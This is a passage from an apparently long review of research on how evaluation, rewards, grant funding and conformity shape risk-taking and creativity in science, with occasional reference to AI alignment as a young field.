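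The people in this model care only about being right, not about credit, disapproval or fitting in. The model also assumes that their private opinions are equally good and independent of each other. Independence is probably the least realistic assumption for a small field. If 25 researchers had the same teachers and read the same essays, their votes would share many errors, and the 2 percent figure would be far too optimistic.

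Dissent in a cascade helps later members but makes the dissenter more likely to be wrong. If Ann and Bob have taken up the idea and Carol dislikes it, she should still think it 70 percent likely to be good. Acting on her own opinion cuts her chance of being right from 70 percent to 30. But if everyone knows that she did so, the next person who dislikes the idea will find the evidence evenly balanced and can act on their own opinion too. Carol could also help later members without lowering her own chance of being right, by joining the others and saying that she had doubts. Cascades form because people can see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. If each person could also see the earlier private opinions, later members would almost certainly end up right.

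*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, describes several ways a group can avoid or escape a wrong cascade. If some people occasionally receive overwhelming private evidence, the group eventually gets the answer right. People also learn more from one another when decisions come in degrees, since a colleague who gives an idea one afternoon a week reveals more than one who can only accept or refuse it. A wider range of choices doesn't always help, though. In Banerjee's model people choose from a continuous range, but some have no information and only an exactly correct choice earns anything, so they may still all settle on the wrong one. Cascades also rest on so little evidence that a modest piece of public news can overturn one that has lasted for years.

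### Whether researchers should talk less

In a cascade, people receive private information without having to work for it, but researchers usually have to work on an idea to learn anything about it. An idea that everybody abandons therefore produces no further evidence. Zollman (2007) modeled this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* and reached the odd conclusion that scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about one another's results.

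In one model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each prescribes whichever drug they currently think is better, counts the successes, and updates their belief using their own results and those of their contacts. Once everyone has gone back to the old drug, nobody learns anything more about the new one. If all the doctors see all the results, an unlucky run can lead everyone to abandon the new drug at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only their own results and those of two neighbours, the unlucky run reaches fewer doctors, and somebody will probably keep testing the new drug. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree but more often agree on the better drug.

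Zollman later showed that doctors who start with extreme beliefs have a similar effect, because it takes more bad luck to change their minds. Stubbornness can substitute for isolation in a community, but a group with both may never agree. He concluded that a field needs diversity that lasts for a while and then ends.

Other philosophers soon began citing these results as a possible argument for less communication among scientists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model over a much wider range of settings. Zollman had used groups of three to ten doctors and given the new drug a success rate of 50.1 percent. With ten doctors, each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. The ring also helped little in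 larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, doctors who all shared their results found the better drug 99.12 percent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while those in a ring always found it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

The benefit appeared only when the group was small, each round brought little data and the options were hard to tell apart. These conditions seem to fit a pre-paradigmatic field fairly well. Rosenstock and colleagues would not want anyone to rely on that resemblance, because nobody knows which real communities match which settings. They also noted that the advice would be strange, since the people with the least data would be the ones who should share less of it. They would prefer that some researchers keep exploring the less promising option, or that the field demand more evidence before it settles. Both would let everyone see all the results.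 In a related model, where people sometimes try the apparently worse option on purpose, full communication can outperform the ring.

This criticism leaves the case for dissent mostly intact. Rosenstock and colleagues found temporary diversity of belief useful in all the models they discussed, and only isolation was a poor way to achieve it in most cases. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now similarly concludes that diversity helps with difficult problems but does little for easy ones, which individuals can solve by themselves. He calls exploration a kind of public good, because the explorer risks a worse result by trying an option that is probably inferior, while the whole group learns from it. People who consider only their own results therefore tend to explore too little. He adds that keeping a group diverse delays agreement and can split it into hostile camps.

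For someone deciding how to work in such a field, all this supports reading everything and persisting with an idea anyway. It gives much less support to avoiding colleagues to protect the idea from them.

### When nobody can see who is succeeding

Researchers in a young field may not know what success would look like, whereas the doctors in Zollman's model always know whether a patient has recovered. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) describes a model closer to the young field's situation, which was run 2,301 times. Its simulated scientists explore a world in which a few regions contain real patterns and the rest is noise. Each scientist collects data and fits a small neural network to it as a theory. Scientists whose theories fit poorly are more likely to copy parts of somebody else's.

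Louis and Dubova measured each theory's perceived success, meaning how well it fitted the data that the simulated scientists had gathered, and its actual success, meaning how well it fitted the true patterns, including those nobody had yet sampled. Perceived success was consistently higher. The gap grew when scientists preferred to copy the theories that seemed to be doing best, and it was also larger in more complex worlds. This copying eliminated bad theories efficiently but narrowed the search, and the group failed to find better ones. When the scientists adjusted their habits to raise perceived success, actual success fell.

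The model's scientists have no careers or reputations and consider only how well a theory seems to work, so careerism can't explain the result. But they judge theories poorly because they test each one on the same sort of data that produced it. Real scientists can ask a hostile colleague to find a case where the theory fails, but the model includes no such critic. The finding therefore applies best to fields with little outside testing, and Navaie's small sample suggests that alignment may be one.

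Unlike the scientists in Louis and Dubova's model, authors who need a favourable review try to look successful. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) treats automated research and peer review as a game in which authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Its main concern is that a community may come to favour research that satisfies evaluators but contributes less to discovery. Automation could make this worse because it lets researchers adapt much more quickly to whatever reviewers reward.

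### Why a failed project looks like laziness

Most scientists say they want more risky research, and they run the committees that could reward it. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom offer an explanation for why scientists still avoid risk. In their model, a scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Colleagues can't see either choice, only the result, and they agree on the result's value.

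Riskier projects are more likely to produce nothing publishable, but their results are more valuable when they succeed. When a project produces nothing, the community can't tell whether the scientist tried something bold or did very little. If it rewarded both fully, nobody would have a reason to work. So it has to reward published results more, which also punishes honest failure. It could make up for this with enormous rewards for the greatest discoveries, but then most scientists would risk getting little reward for years of effort. Gross and Bergstrom assume that scientists dislike that risk. Since scientists set their own rewards, they choose a more even scheme and accept safer research.

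In one numerical example, a scientist who works as hard as possible and takes a risk r publishes with probability 1 − r, and the published result is worth r on average. Average output is therefore r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when half of all projects fail. Under the rewards that the scientists would choose for themselves, they are happier but take less risk and work less hard, so output falls by nearly a fifth, to about 0.203.

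The distortion disappears if colleagues can observe effort, even if they can't observe risk. The community could then reward everyone who worked hard and treat failures as bad luck. This suggests that a researcher with an unusual idea can benefit from a mentor or close colleague who sees the work from week to week. Even without an opinion on whether the idea is right, that person can vouch that a failed project was a serious attempt. Funders who ask only for a list of publications can't tell whether it was, and Gross and Bergstrom note that some of them request such lists while also running programmes for risky research.

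They proved their result only for the case in which effort affects nothing but the chance of publishing. A second numerical example, in which effort also improves the study's result, gave the same answer. The scientists in the model are all alike, and each does a single study. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on a result's value, which is optimistic for a pre-paradigmatic field. Where people disagree, a bold project that succeeds may look like a failure to half the field, so the pressure to play safe should be stronger than in the model.

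A field can also become cautious without anyone preferring caution. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), Cailin O'Connor, one of the critics of Zollman's result, simulated a population of laboratories in which the habits of those that earned more credit spread at the expense of the others. Every simulated community eventually became either entirely conservative or entirely risk-taking, a uniformity that Kitcher hoped ambition would prevent. Larger rewards for risky successes made the risk-taking outcome more common, but O'Connor asks how a community that wanted to offer them would identify which successes had been risky.

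In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, a response to Gross and Bergstrom from the Research on Research Institute, Curry isn't sure that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries, though he admits he hasn't looked closely at the evidence. Gross and Bergstrom assume in their model that a riskier project always has a more valuable result on average, if it produces one at all. If that is often false, cautious scientists harm their field less than the model implies.

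## Laboratory experiments on evaluation, reward and conformity

Scientists in the mathematical models respond to rewards by switching projects, taking less risk or making less effort. None of the models allows for people thinking less well when they expect to be judged. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by giving people a small creative task, telling some of them that experts will assess the result, and comparing the two groups' work.

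### Collages and poems

The psychologist Teresa Amabile published the first experiment on expected evaluation in 1979. University students made paper collages, and some expected art experts to evaluate their work and show them the evaluations. Artists later rated all the collages. Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, report that students who expected an evaluation generally made less creative collages and found the activity less interesting.

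Two follow-up experiments gave the same result. In *Social Influences on Creativity* (Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield, 1984), 48 undergraduate women each wrote a five-line poem about joy, supposedly to provide a handwriting sample. Half heard that expert judges would also rate the poem and that they would receive a copy of the ratings. Ten poets scored the poems on a 40-point scale. The average was about 23 for women who expected no evaluation and 17 for those who did. In the second experiment, 40 women made collages, and the averages were about 22 without expected evaluation and 18 with it. The published statistics imply differences of roughly 1.1 and 0.85 standard deviations, which are large effects for social psychology.

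The presence of other people harmed creativity much less than evaluation did. Some of the women wrote their poems in groups of four, and it made no difference to their creativity. Some of the collage-makers believed that people were watching them through a one-way mirror, and their work was slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Someone who wants to avoid the effects of evaluation doesn't seem to need to work alone.

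Amabile (1985), in *Motivation and Creativity*, then tried to produce the effect without any evaluation. Her 72 participants, mostly students, spent an average of six hours a week on creative writing. Each wrote a short poem about snow and read a story. One group then spent five minutes ranking seven internal reasons for writing, such as liking to play with words. Another ranked seven external reasons, such as impressing teachers or getting into graduate school, and a control group ranked nothing. Everyone then wrote a poem about laughter.

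The first poems were about equally good in all three groups. Twelve poets gave the second poems an average of 18.8 out of 40 in the control group, 19.9 in the internal group and 15.7 in the external group. Based on Amabile's test statistics, the external group scored about 0.66 standard deviations below the control group and 0.86 below the internal group. Thinking about internal reasons made no reliable difference, perhaps because these writers already wrote for the sake of writing.

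Amabile found it "startling" that five minutes could do this. Psychologists have since become much warier of brief prompts with large effects, because many such effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. This experiment had only about 24 writers in each group, so its estimate could be far too high. The list of external reasons may also have simply put the writers in a bad mood.

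The twelve poets who judged the second poems agreed only weakly with one another. Each worked alone and used their own idea of creativity, and their combined scores had a reliability of 0.78. If k judges' scores correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of their total is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so with twelve judges a reliability of 0.78 implies an average correlation of only about 0.23 between pairs of poets. A writer who showed a poem to one judge would have learned little about what the other eleven thought. The safety researchers in the *TASTE* exercise had similar trouble agreeing, and a newcomer with a single mentor should probably treat that mentor's opinion as one noisy score.

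### What a judge does to the work

Amabile thought that expecting to be judged makes a task feel like a means to an end, so people enjoy it less and explore less. Utman (1997) summarises a similar view from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who thought that external goals make people feel pressured and behave less flexibly. In *When Rewards Kill Creativity*, Sawyer focuses on attention and argues that creativity is about the process, not the endpoint. A person who keeps wondering what the judge will think has less attention left for the problem.

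The evidence for any of these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In 1984, the collage-makers who expected evaluation said they were more anxious and somewhat more distracted, but they didn't report less interest in the activity. Those most concerned about evaluation made the least creative work. In the 1979 experiment, one group expected their creativity to be evaluated and received specific instructions on how to make a creative collage. They also lost interest, yet artists rated their collages as more creative than those of people who received the same instructions but didn't expect evaluation. So a loss of interest can't fully explain the effect.

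Amabile excluded that group from her claim because someone following a recipe isn't doing a creative task. Her theory covers only tasks with no clear path to a solution. When the path is clear, she expected evaluation to do no harm, or even to help. Much of Kuhn's normal science falls between the two, since researchers have examples to follow but still have to find the answer. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers have even less to follow when they choose a problem and work out how to attack it, so if Amabile is right, evaluation should do the most damage there. The same researchers also have to check code, run controls and cite earlier work correctly, and strict evaluation will probably improve all of that.

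### Information and control

Researchers can't do without evaluation, so it matters whether some kinds do less harm than others. Deci and Ryan distinguished controlling feedback, which people see as a way of monitoring or steering them, from informational feedback, which tells them how well they are doing. Amabile and Pillemer describe a 2001 laboratory experiment in which Christina Shalley and Jill Perry-Smith compared the two. People who expected informational evaluation were more creative and more interested in the task than people who expected controlling evaluation.

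Amabile eventually revised her theory to allow for this. According to *Gender Differences in the Effects of Extrinsic Motivation on Creativity* (Baer, 1998), she came to think that external motivators could help people, particularly those who were already keen, by informing them, confirming their competence or enabling them to do interesting work. Olah's fellowship seems to fit this description because it came with few instructions and paid for work he already wanted to do.

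Feedback meant to be informational does not always feel that way. Baer told some seventh-grade art students that he would give them no grade, only comments on their strengths as artists. The girls in this group made less creative collages than girls who expected no comments, averaging 2.3 against 3.0 on a five-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The boys' scores barely differed. Baer points out that constructive feedback from a stranger is not the same as feedback from a trusted teacher.

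The same sentence can also be informational from one person and controlling from another. "I don't think this will work" is useful from a colleague with no power over the listener, because the listener can ask why and then ignore it. It sounds more like an instruction when it comes from the person who decides the listener's salary for next year. A researcher with an unusual idea would do well to get early criticism from people who don't control their funding.

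### Who is most affected

Expected evaluation doesn't harm everyone. Baer describes a poem-writing experiment in which expecting evaluation had no overall effect, but shy people who expected it wrote less creative poems than people who were not shy. In another experiment, Regina Conti and Amabile asked computer science students to write programs. When they expected evaluation, the more skilled students wrote less creative programs and the less skilled students wrote more creative ones. Perhaps the weaker students needed a reason to try, which would make evaluation useful to beginners and more of a burden later. That possibility is a reason for caution about removing evaluation from training altogether, as the alignment programme AFFINE tried to do.

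Many of Amabile's early experiments included only women, because women had made better collages than men in her initial work and she wanted to avoid that complication. In *Gender Differences in the Effects of Anticipated Evaluation on Creativity*, Baer (1997) tested whether the effect was the same in boys. He had 128 eighth-graders write a poem and a story for their own teachers, who promised not to evaluate the work. Several days later they wrote another of each for a visitor, who said that state experts would assess the work and send the results to their teachers. The girls' average score fell from 3.01 to 2.62 on a five-point scale, while the boys' barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.66. Everyone wrote the unevaluated pieces first, so boredom might explain some of the girls' decline, though it should have lowered the boys' scores too.

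Baer found the same pattern in collages by early-adolescent girls. Those who expected a state assessment averaged 2.5, against 3.3 for those who didn't, and those offered bonus points towards their art grade averaged 2.1, against 3.5 for those offered nothing. Neither evaluation nor reward made a significant difference to the boys. Among second-graders, evaluation had no clear effect on the girls and may have helped the boys. However, Baer assigned whole classes to each condition, usually two to a side, so ordinary differences between classes could account for part of the results. He chose early adolescents because they are especially conscious of gender, and Amabile's creative writers included men and women in about equal numbers, so I would not expect his results to predict which adult researchers suffer most from evaluation.

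People may be able to learn to resist the effect. Beth Hennessey and her colleagues trained children to focus on what they enjoyed about a task and to keep some mental distance from rewards. The training limited the harm, and Baer reports that the trained children were sometimes more creative with a reward than without one. Sawyer says Amabile's research helps him keep external rewards from spoiling his enjoyment of research and writing, although he still struggles with students who badly need an A.

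### The dispute over rewards

Researchers have argued for much longer about rewards than about evaluation. In the typical experiment, some people are rewarded for an interesting activity such as solving puzzles. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzles and other things to do, and records whether they carry on without a reward. If they carry on less than people who were never rewarded, the reward has undermined their intrinsic motivation, their interest in the activity for its own sake.

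In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of about 100 studies and found little sign of this. They defended the analysis in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996), arguing that rewards did harm only under restricted and easily avoided conditions. Eisenberger and Cameron made the same argument about creativity in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*.

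Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Rewards for engaging in a task reduced people's later willingness to do it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. The first figure means that about two-thirds of unrewarded people kept at the activity more than the average rewarded person did. Praise and other positive feedback increased interest. Two years later, in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci and colleagues called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. The two groups disagreed partly about dull tasks, which give people no interest to lose. By then Cameron's group had produced a fourth meta-analysis, and Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative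 effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, thought it repeated the errors of the first three.

The two sides disagreed less about the data than their tone suggests. The harm appears mainly when people expect a tangible reward and have to do the task to get it. A teacher can easily avoid that combination by giving praise or surprise prizes, but a researcher who lives on project grants cannot, because a project grant is an expected, tangible reward for doing a particular task.

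Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, re-examined the question using 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The old result held up well for behaviour. Expected rewards reduced people's later willingness to do the activity by 0.41 standard deviations, and positive feedback increased it by 0.33. Unexpected rewards, and rewards that didn't depend on doing a specific task, had no significant effect. The evidence was much weaker for self-reported interest.

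Lehtivuori also analysed 42 samples of workers and found no overall relationship between rewards and interest in the job. Higher base salary was associated with slightly more interest, while performance pay had no relationship with interest on average. Where people saw performance pay as more controlling than informational, it was associated with slightly less interest. These are correlations, and interesting jobs may pay better. But both sets of findings favour a stipend paid regardless of results over a payment for each result.

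Advocates of rewards have a better case on creativity than on interest. In 2012 Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi combined 60 studies of rewards and creative performance. Rewards for creativity itself tended to increase it, especially when people also got useful feedback and had some choice. Rewards for finishing a task, or for performing well in general, had a slight negative effect. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) found that interest was the better predictor of the quality of people's work and incentives the better predictor of its quantity. *How do Incentives Affect Creativity?* (2012) compared a flat fee, payment by results and a tournament on a creative word task, and found that individual skill mattered far more than the method of payment.

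A funder can pay for originality only if it can recognise original work, and the kind of reward may matter too. *Social-Recognition versus Financial Incentives?* (Mehta and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies in which people could earn either money or public recognition for being creative. Money made them concentrate on performing well and strengthened their drive to be original. Recognition made them think about social norms and weakened that drive. Mehta told the University of Illinois that most earlier studies used children and did not tell them that the reward was for creativity.

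Hagstrom expected the wish for recognition to affect which problems scientists choose. Mehta's studies suggest that it could also make their work on those problems less original. The participants were doing short tasks, not building careers, so the studies are more a reason to look for the effect in science than evidence that it exists there.

### Other people's answers

Unlike the experiments so far, Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s let participants know what other people thought of the question. He seated one participant among several actors and asked them all which of three lines matched a fourth. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, the participant went along with them about a third of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell to about a quarter of that rate. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 participants in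 Switzerland. Their results, published in 2023, showed a conformity rate of 33 percent, nearly the same as Asch's. It fell only to 25 percent when they paid participants for correct answers.

Asch's participants could see the right answer, while a researcher with an unusual idea usually can't. That should make holding out against a unanimous group harder, and also less clearly wise. But the effect of an ally is encouraging, because one person who takes the idea seriously is much easier to find than a majority.

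People also shift their answers towards one another's without pressure. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked groups of twelve students in Zurich factual questions, such as how long a border is or how many crimes were committed in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the other students' estimates or the average estimate. These students' answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

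Simon Farrell replied that individual students had improved, and both findings can be true. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170. Their average is 110. If each then moves halfway towards that average, the guesses become 85, 105 and 140. On average, people are now 20 away from the truth instead of 37, so looking at the others' guesses was sensible. But the group's average is still 110, and the range of guesses has halved. Someone who saw only the new guesses could easily take the narrower range as evidence that the answer is near 110.

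For a question like this, losing the extreme guesses does little damage as long as someone recorded them. But in research people act on their guesses, and if nobody still believes in 170, nobody tries the project that depends on it. Sharing reasons as well as decisions would prevent an information cascade, but this can still happen. Researchers can guard against it by writing down what they think of a question before they find out what everybody else thinks.

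Approval can attract further approval, as in Merton's Matthew effect. This is hard to measure in real careers, because successful people may also be better at their work. In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning success at random on four websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they took 200 projects with no backers and gave money to half of them. Roughly 70 percent of the funded projects attracted other donors, against about 40 percent of the rest. Giving awards to Wikipedia editors, favourable ratings to product reviewers and signatures to online petitions also led other people to give more of the same.

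A larger initial gift did little more than a small one. This suggests that getting a first small grant may matter more to a newcomer than getting a large grant instead of a small one. The Kickstarter projects that did not receive a gift were just as good on average, but most of them raised nothing.

### From minutes to years

Amabile thought her results had implications for working life, reasoning that if a brief external focus harms creativity, a lasting one should too. That may be right, but the poems took twenty minutes and the collages fifteen, which is too short to show how evaluation affects a researcher over several years. The researcher might get used to it and stop noticing it, or might slowly lose the habit of exploring. The experiments also couldn't show the harm of going without criticism, which could set a researcher back years but matters very little to a student making a collage.

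Lehtivuori notes that experimenters usually measure interest in one task soon after people have received the reward, whereas workplace researchers ask about a whole job while people are still being paid. A scientist halfway through a grant is in the same position as those employees, and harm from rewards is hardest to detect there.

Almost everyone in these experiments had to do the task they were given. Approval could make their collages worse, but they couldn't give up collages for something the judges liked better. Researchers can change subject, and external validation probably affects them more seriously by influencing that choice. The puzzle experiments come closest to testing this, because they record what people choose to do once nobody is rewarding them. To test it properly, a funder could randomly assign new researchers to receive either an unconditional stipend or the same money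 with regular reviews, then find out what each was working on a year after the money ran out.

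## What careers and grants show about risk-taking

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method could work. The review of his renewal application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize.

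Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell Capecchi's story in *Incentives and Creativity* but suspect that it isn't typical. Capecchi said that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the data had not come in time. A scientist who made the same gamble and lost might have had to close the laboratory, and few people would have heard about it. Grant records include more such scientists because funders keep lists of everyone who applied.

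Most of the records come from biomedicine, where researchers largely agree on methods. Capecchi's reviewers doubted that he would succeed, but they accepted his evidence when he did. In a pre-paradigmatic field, they might also have disputed whether he had shown anything. So the records are fairly good evidence of how scientists respond to money, security and rejection, but poor evidence of whether a field without shared standards would recognise a bold success. Citations are also the main measure of success in these records, and in a field split into rival schools, a paper's citations may depend largely on the size of its author's school.

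### Funding that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, tries to give scientists more freedom to take risks than NIH gave Capecchi. It usually appoints them for five years and renews them at least once. They can abandon a project that isn't working, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three years, paid for a particular project and was hard to renew after a failure.

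HHMI investigators who want renewal still have to submit their five best papers and defend their work before a panel of leading scientists from outside the institute. But the first review is lenient. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointments at that stage, compared with 28 percent of those who reached the second review, and a stronger publication record improved the chances of renewal only at the second review.

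Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed ordinary grants. The HHMI investigators had stronger records even before their appointments, so the researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled them and compared changes in each group's output over time. By this estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number that were among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics than the prizewinners did.

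These gains took four or five years to appear. For the first three years, the two groups published at about the same rate, so a funder that checked the results after one ordinary grant cycle would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

If the investigators were taking more risks, they should have failed more often. They published 35 percent more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence that HHMI did more than pick people who were about to succeed. But someone who publishes more will usually have more papers of every kind. On a comparable estimate, the investigators published about 26 percent more papers overall, so the share that flopped rose by less than a tenth. The investigators' changes of topic are better evidence of risk-taking.

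Selection may explain part of the gap in hits. HHMI's judges look for scientists who have already had a big success independent of their mentors, and good judges may notice that someone is about to try something new before it shows in their publications. Candidates had to be nominated by their universities, which makes it less likely that adventurous people sorted themselves into the programme, though universities may have favoured them too. The investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The comparison can't separate the effect of patience from that of money or good feedback, and it covers only people who were already stars.

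Tenure lets researchers compare the same people before and after they gain job security. In 2025 Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues did this for more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. After tenure, they produced more novel work but fewer highly cited papers. The academics were also getting older and taking on other duties, so security may not be the whole explanation. But the shift towards novelty fits Koppman and Leahey's finding that senior sociologists were more willing to use unusual methods, so security does seem to encourage exploration.

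### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by comparing applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it. Reviewers can't reliably rank proposals so close to the cutoff, so the two groups should be about equally good. If their careers then diverge, the grant is probably responsible. This method, called regression discontinuity, provides no direct evidence about people far from the cutoff, including anyone whose idea the reviewers considered absurd.

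Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. The narrow winners were more likely to win a mid-career grant later (26 percent, against 10 percent of the narrow losers). After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more on average, not counting the first grant. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, against 19 percent of the losers.

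The winners' publications and citations were similar to the losers' both before and after the competition, so their research was not noticeably better. The first grant may have impressed later reviewers, as Merton's Matthew effect would predict, or it may have given winners time to write better proposals.

The losers also contributed to the gap by applying less often for the mid-career grant. Only 40 percent of them applied, compared with 59 percent of the winners, and Bol and colleagues found that this was not because they had left academia or the country. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of losers and 44 percent of winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a second grant instead of 10 percent.

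A narrow rejection was therefore almost no evidence of a person's ability, but many people seem to have treated it as if it were. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came. This would cost funders very little and help newcomers distinguish missing out on money from a judgment of their idea.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed NIH grants between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. In the first five years after the decision, 16.1 percent of the near-misses' papers were among the most-cited 5 percent for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the narrow winners' papers. A similar gap remained over the next five years. The two groups published about the same number of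 papers, although the near-misses had less NIH money at first.

These figures cover only scientists who stayed active in the NIH system. A single near-miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from that system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bol and colleagues counted everyone who had applied, including people who stopped competing and so won no later grants. Wang and colleagues left out those who had left research and measured how highly cited the others' papers were. Narrow winners can get more money and better jobs even if the narrow losers who stay in research write more highly cited papers.

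### Who is left after a rejection

Wang and colleagues thought the near-misses had probably improved, perhaps by learning from failure or working harder. But if rejection drives out weaker researchers, the survivors will look better even if nobody has improved. To check for this, they removed narrow winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed those who had published the fewest hits and the most papers, which should have raised the remaining winners' average as much as possible. The near-misses still did better. The survivors in the two groups had also looked alike before the funding decision.

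This correction can fail if winners and near-misses leave for different reasons. Suppose each group starts with 100 scientists who all write the same number of papers. Fifty are strong, and 20 percent of their papers become hits. The other fifty are weaker, and 6 percent of theirs do. Thirty of the winners leave for reasons unrelated to their research, such as a family move. Forty-two of the near-misses leave, mostly weaker scientists who doubt they would succeed next time.

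| | Narrow winners | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scientists who leave | 15 | 5 |
| Weaker scientists who leave | 15 | 37 |
| Strong scientists who stay | 35 | 45 |
| Weaker scientists who stay | 35 | 13 |
| Hit rate of those who stay | 13.0% | 16.9% |

The remaining near-misses have a clearly higher hit rate than the winners, although nobody's work has changed. Removing 12 weaker winners leaves 58 people in each group but raises the winners' hit rate only to 14.4 percent, so most of the false advantage remains.

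A replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, used records from six funders in Europe and North America and found signs that something like this had happened. Among applicants who later reapplied, those who had been rejected had more citations than those who had been funded. The difference disappeared when the replicators counted all applicants near the cutoff, including those who didn't reapply. A referee noted that the advantage among reapplicants seemed to come from one funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

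The advantage of winning replicated more clearly, but it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Near the cutoff, 20 percent of funded applicants later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18 percent of unfunded ones. Earlier winners applied again more often, but reviewers did not clearly score them higher. Most funders had no exact cutoff, and the replicators could not follow applicants who went to a different funder, so these estimates are less precise than the Dutch ones.

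A narrow rejection probably doesn't make people better researchers. Those who persist are more likely to have been good already, or at least to have had citations that encouraged them to continue. Newcomers can still take some comfort from these studies, because narrowly rejected applicants did not go on to do worse work, and the main danger was that they would stop.

Wang and colleagues also found that the near-misses' success couldn't be explained by more novel work, better collaborators or a change of institution. The one suggestive difference was that the near-misses published more in "hot topic" areas. This didn't explain the gap in citations either, but it is a hint that rejection may push some people towards problems their colleagues already care about.

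Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 people who won awards from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 applicants rejected at the final stage. They weighted the two groups to match on age, earlier publications, previous funding and other characteristics. The awards led to more research income later but made no significant difference to publications or citations overall. This design is weaker than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff, because the council may have noticed qualities that were not in the data.

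Stavropoulou and Viney found that women who won an award were cited more than women who didn't, but found no such difference among men. Women interviewed about their awards valued the protected time and maternity policies, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave. This support is a plausible explanation for the result, since a grant may help most when it protects someone from an interruption that would otherwise end a project. But the published margins of error are wide enough that the difference between women and men could be due to chance.

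### How reviewers and readers treat novelty

A reviewer may score a novel proposal low out of prejudice against new ideas or because the proposal is bad. In a field experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues separated some of the possible causes of low scores. In a seed-grant competition at a leading American medical school, they had 142 researchers each score 15 of 150 proposals. They assigned the proposals at random and hid the applicants' identities. They measured novelty by looking for pairs of medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier publications.

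Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The team had assigned the proposals at random, so the second result can't be due to experts having received worse ones. Experts may see flaws that others miss, or they may be harder to impress. If a newcomer gets a harsh opinion from the nearest specialist and a warm one from someone in another field, the specialist's closed-mindedness may not fully explain the difference.

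Boudreau's team could not tell whether the reviewers were wrong about novelty, because nobody carried out all 150 projects. Highly novel proposals might have been worse on average and still have included a few excellent ones, which a funder that took only the highest average scores would have missed.

In a 2017 paper, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tracked citations to scientific articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs that were less closely related. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 percent over about fifteen years, but not over the first three. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and much of their eventual recognition came from other fields.

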